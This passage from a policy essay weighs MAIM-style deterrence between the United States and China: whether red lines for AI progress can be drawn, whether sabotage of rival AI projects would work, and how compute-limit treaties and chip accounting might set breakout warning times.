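MIRI is more worried that the line comes too late. It borrows the word "breakout" for the gap between an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software unsupervised, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. If that gap lasted days or weeks, a rival would have to notice and respond almost at once. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. That would leave time for sabotage, but nobody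 has observed a recursion, so the projections can't settle how long one would take.

An earlier line, drawn around research ability, would forbid ordinary products, because a model built to be a better programmer will probably also be better at AI research. MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding flaws in software. They can also improve a model considerably after training it, so a model that tests below the line may later cross it.

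A foreign government would know even less about an AI project than its developer does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something that it needs inspections to detect. The state could avoid this problem by threatening assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but MIRI says that would be unprecedented.

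The circularity is probably weaker than MIRI suggests. Governments imposed sanctions on Iran without having caught it at the last step before a bomb, and those sanctions helped persuade it to accept extra inspections in 2015. Rough knowledge and a mild penalty may be enough to start negotiations. But Iran was already bound by a treaty that required inspections, and neither the United States nor China has accepted anything similar for AI.

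Hendrycks and Khoja consider precise lines useful but unnecessary. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Law also relies on loose terms such as "reasonable". Rivals could begin with ambiguous lines and clarify them in continuing talks. If the talks failed, an early, limited act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

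These comparisons don't apply easily to AI. Everyone would notice if the power grid went dark, so the only uncertainty is how large an attack would bring retaliation. With AI research, outsiders may not know that anything has happened. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court eventually decides what it covers, but the United States and China share no such court.

Sabotage is also an unreliable way to send a message. MIRI notes that developers might not immediately notice damage to a model in training. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter without anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, since a state will fear losing its project either way. They are right about the fear, but a warning can change a rival's behaviour only if the rival recognises it as one and can guess what it was for.

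### Whether sabotage would be enough

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, because a developer can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about an AI race, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both sides kept advancing, though more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that these exercises are a small sample.

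A government that expects to win lasting dominance may accept a delay. The threat would then have to extend beyond AI projects, which could start a wider war. In a related objection, an early critique by RAND's Iskander Rehman and two colleagues argued that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop voluntarily.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might avoid the methods that others had singled out as most dangerous. They think the targets are vulnerable for now, since leading models need billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

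This is a good answer to the claim that sabotage would be useless, but it changes the purpose of the line. A line that only makes a project slower and more expensive is closer to Schelling's graduated punishments than to a red line, and it could work without agreement on exactly where the danger begins.

### Errors, legitimacy and timing

Jason Arnold's commentary in AI Frontiers focuses on the mistakes governments might make about a rival's progress. A government might sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation, or miss a real breakthrough until the rival was far ahead. More spying would not necessarily prevent these mistakes. Access that shows a spy how far a rival has got would also let the spy steal its methods, so each side has a strong reason to keep the other out. Each might also spread false information to seem further behind than it was.

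Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but say the race to superintelligence creates them with or without MAIM. They say MAIM would reduce them through talks, verification and a known ladder of responses. Governments would spy on each other and misread the results even without MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a recursion is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has promised nothing. Netanyahu faced a little of this pressure when Amos Yadlin said that Iran had crossed the 2012 line. Arnold does not want to abandon MAIM, but he asks for better measurements and clear thresholds for action.

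In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD point by point. Under MAD, a nuclear missile launch is an unmistakable signal to retaliate. AI advances gradually, so they ask which step China should treat as too much. They add in a footnote that building nuclear weapons is itself the red line for countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers, and they call that line quite clear and visible.

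The Iranian dispute suggests that even a nuclear programme can lack an agreed red line, since American and Israeli leaders could not agree whether a stock of uranium or a finished weapon should count. AI's lack of agreed red lines therefore looks less unusual beside a nuclear programme, which is the closer comparison, than beside a missile launch.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would carry out the threat. People now see training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They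 also argue that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotaging it is a form of self-defence. Other governments would accept that argument only if they agreed that the project in question was such a bid.

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, returned to the subject in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* after Hendrycks and Khoja had replied. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could justify a war, partly because "there's no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". He adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He fears that the two would watch each other with near paranoia, in what the earlier critique called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

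Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be a clear point at which to act. They write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation by itself. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country absolute power.

Each position makes sense in the future it assumes. A sudden leap in AI would give a rival a clear moment to act, while slow progress would provide no such moment and little need for one. The difficult case is progress fast enough to frighten a rival but too smooth to single out a date for action. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before fits this middle case better than either extreme.

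### Would leaders attack without a marker?

People who want to prevent a war over AI could see the lack of a red line as an advantage. The uranium readings gave Iran's attackers a public reason to strike and helped them name targets. A leader who wanted to attack a rival's AI projects would have no inspectors' report to cite and no agreed level that the rival had passed, and many of the possible targets would be buildings that mostly serve ordinary customers.

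Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless activity.

The political scientist James Fearon questions whether a rival's AGI would be dangerous enough to justify an attack. In his contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a country with nuclear weapons could still destroy an attacker's cities. Even if AGI produced an excellent missile defence, that country could try to smuggle bombs in. If he is right, coming second in the race to AGI would not mean subjugation, and governments would have less reason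 to look for a red line.

Fearon's argument can calm leaders only if they believe it. Karl Mueller of RAND writes in the same volume that deterrence depends less on how close AGI is than on how close leaders think it is. He also thinks China might be content to follow the United States closely, copy its research and make better use of the technology. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking suggest this for now. But Delaney estimated about a 70 percent chance that China would come to grasp the threat from an American lead, since he expected its awareness to grow as AI improved.

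Burdette and Demelash (2025), in the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely if a state wanted to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it wanted to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same result.

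The lack of a marker may help to explain that difference. A state that has AGI can find out what it does by using it, and then judge how dangerous it would be in a rival's hands, while a state without it must guess both how close the rival is and what the rival will be able to do. A monopoly doesn't make an attack inevitable, though. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly.

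The opposite argument is that uncertainty could cause an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger and each may expect to win a war. They think that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Arnold describes how fear could escalate. Each side suspects that seeming close to superintelligence would provoke the other to attack, so each has a reason to attack first.

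A simple calculation shows when uncertainty restrains a government and when it does not. Suppose a government believes that there is a probability p that its rival is about to become dominant. Domination would cost it D, and an attack costs C and always works. Attacking looks worthwhile if

p × D > C, or p > C/D.

If an attack might start a nuclear war, its expected harm could be half as large as the harm it was meant to prevent, and the government would have to be more than 50 percent sure that the threat was real. If quiet sabotage would do only a hundredth as much harm as the threat, the government would need to be just over 1 percent sure. If the sabotage had a one in ten chance of working, that threshold would rise only to 10 percent. A trusted marker would push the government's estimate towards zero or 100 percent. Without one, the estimate may stay somewhere in the middle, too low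 to justify open war but high enough to justify sabotage.

Mueller also points out that some attacks on AI would require very little investment, so a state has little reason not to try even when success is unlikely. A state also doesn't have to justify covert sabotage publicly, and the sabotage at Natanz in April 2021 did not follow a breach of any declared red line.

The lack of a shared marker for AI progress probably makes an open strike on a nuclear-armed country less likely but does little to prevent covert attacks. The greatest danger may come when a government discovers sabotage and has to guess how far the attacker intended to go, while the attacker can only guess how advanced the project was.

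### Protecting projects without drawing a line

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose policies that would work without a threshold. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. Their goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, so nobody has to determine how close a rival is to a threshold.

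In Mazarr's version, the United States and China would also formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, while gathering better intelligence and trying not to fall far behind. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would also disperse, conceal and defend AI facilities and prepare society for accidents and attacks. Mueller warns that such protection is expensive, that governments must pay for it in advance, and that attackers can target whichever weak point remains.

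This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardened its projects, rejected demands for transparency and ignored milder warnings, others could take this as proof of its belligerent intentions. By the RAND paper's reasoning, much of the same construction would be stabilising, because a rival has less reason to attack a project that can survive.

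Iran presented the mountain above its Fordow enrichment plant as protection, while Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, saw it as a reason to act quickly. Hardening a site makes an attack less useful once the work is finished, but while the work is under way it may persuade a rival that time is running out. A government that followed RAND's advice to harden its data centres would be safer if it did so before anyone feared what was inside them.

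### Lines by agreement

A negotiated limit could be set much earlier than full automation. MIRI recommends setting it at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily than research. This would forestall advanced AI instead of regulating only its last stages of development, though MIRI accepts that it would delay some benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

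Barnett and Scher want governments to start by building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI work, and eventually to use it. Their agenda leaves open how much computing power would need monitoring during a halt. It also leaves to future research the breakout questions of how long a state would take to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI ability.

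A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The limit is easy to state, but developers passed it years ago, so they would be over the line from the first day, as Iran would have been under Witkoff's demand for zero enrichment.

An AI breakout time under a compute limit might measure how long a cheating state would need to reach a forbidden amount with chips that nobody knew about. Suppose it had 10,000 hidden chips, each running at a third of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. To reach 10²⁶ operations, it would need

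10²⁶ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ / 3) = 3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 347 days.

That warning time is close to the one-year standard of the 2015 agreement with Iran. But if training became three times as efficient each year, after two years the cheater would need only about 39 days to produce an equally capable model. To keep the warning time at a year, inspectors would then have to be sure that no more than about 1,100 chips were missing. The calculation also assumes that danger begins at 10²⁶ operations, which nobody has shown.

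Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, thinks inspectors could keep such a count. In the Perry World House volume, he suggests accounting for how large companies and countries use their chips, so that the unaccounted-for "dark compute" is acceptably small. Chips can do only a finite number of calculations a second, and few companies make the best ones. He doubts that outside observation alone could tell civilian from military use, so he would combine it with checks built into hardware and software.

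Brundage also wants graded penalties with clear triggers, starting with lost access to chips and trade and ending, in extreme cases, with military action by a coalition. He sees a critical difference between this and a pre-emptive strike, which arises partly because no defined standards exist. With a defined standard, a government would at least know what to avoid. But a standard needs an agreed means of enforcement as well as a numerical limit. The IAEA board's finding against Iran in June 2025 helped Israel to justify an attack that no international body had approved.

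Public campaigns have mostly called for red lines without specifying how to measure them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 prominent people in September 2025, urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. It covered uses and behaviour that no government should allow, but set no level of compute or capability at which AI progress itself would become unacceptable.

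The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026 but did not set a limit. Hendrycks and Khoja would need such talks, since they expect rivals to clarify vague warnings by discussing specific developments. Mazarr suggests starting with dangers that both governments fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Fearon also sees a common interest there, but he warns that monitoring would be hard because the same science has enormous benefits. A red line against helping terrorists would not require either government to reveal how close it was to superintelligence, or to guess how close the other was.
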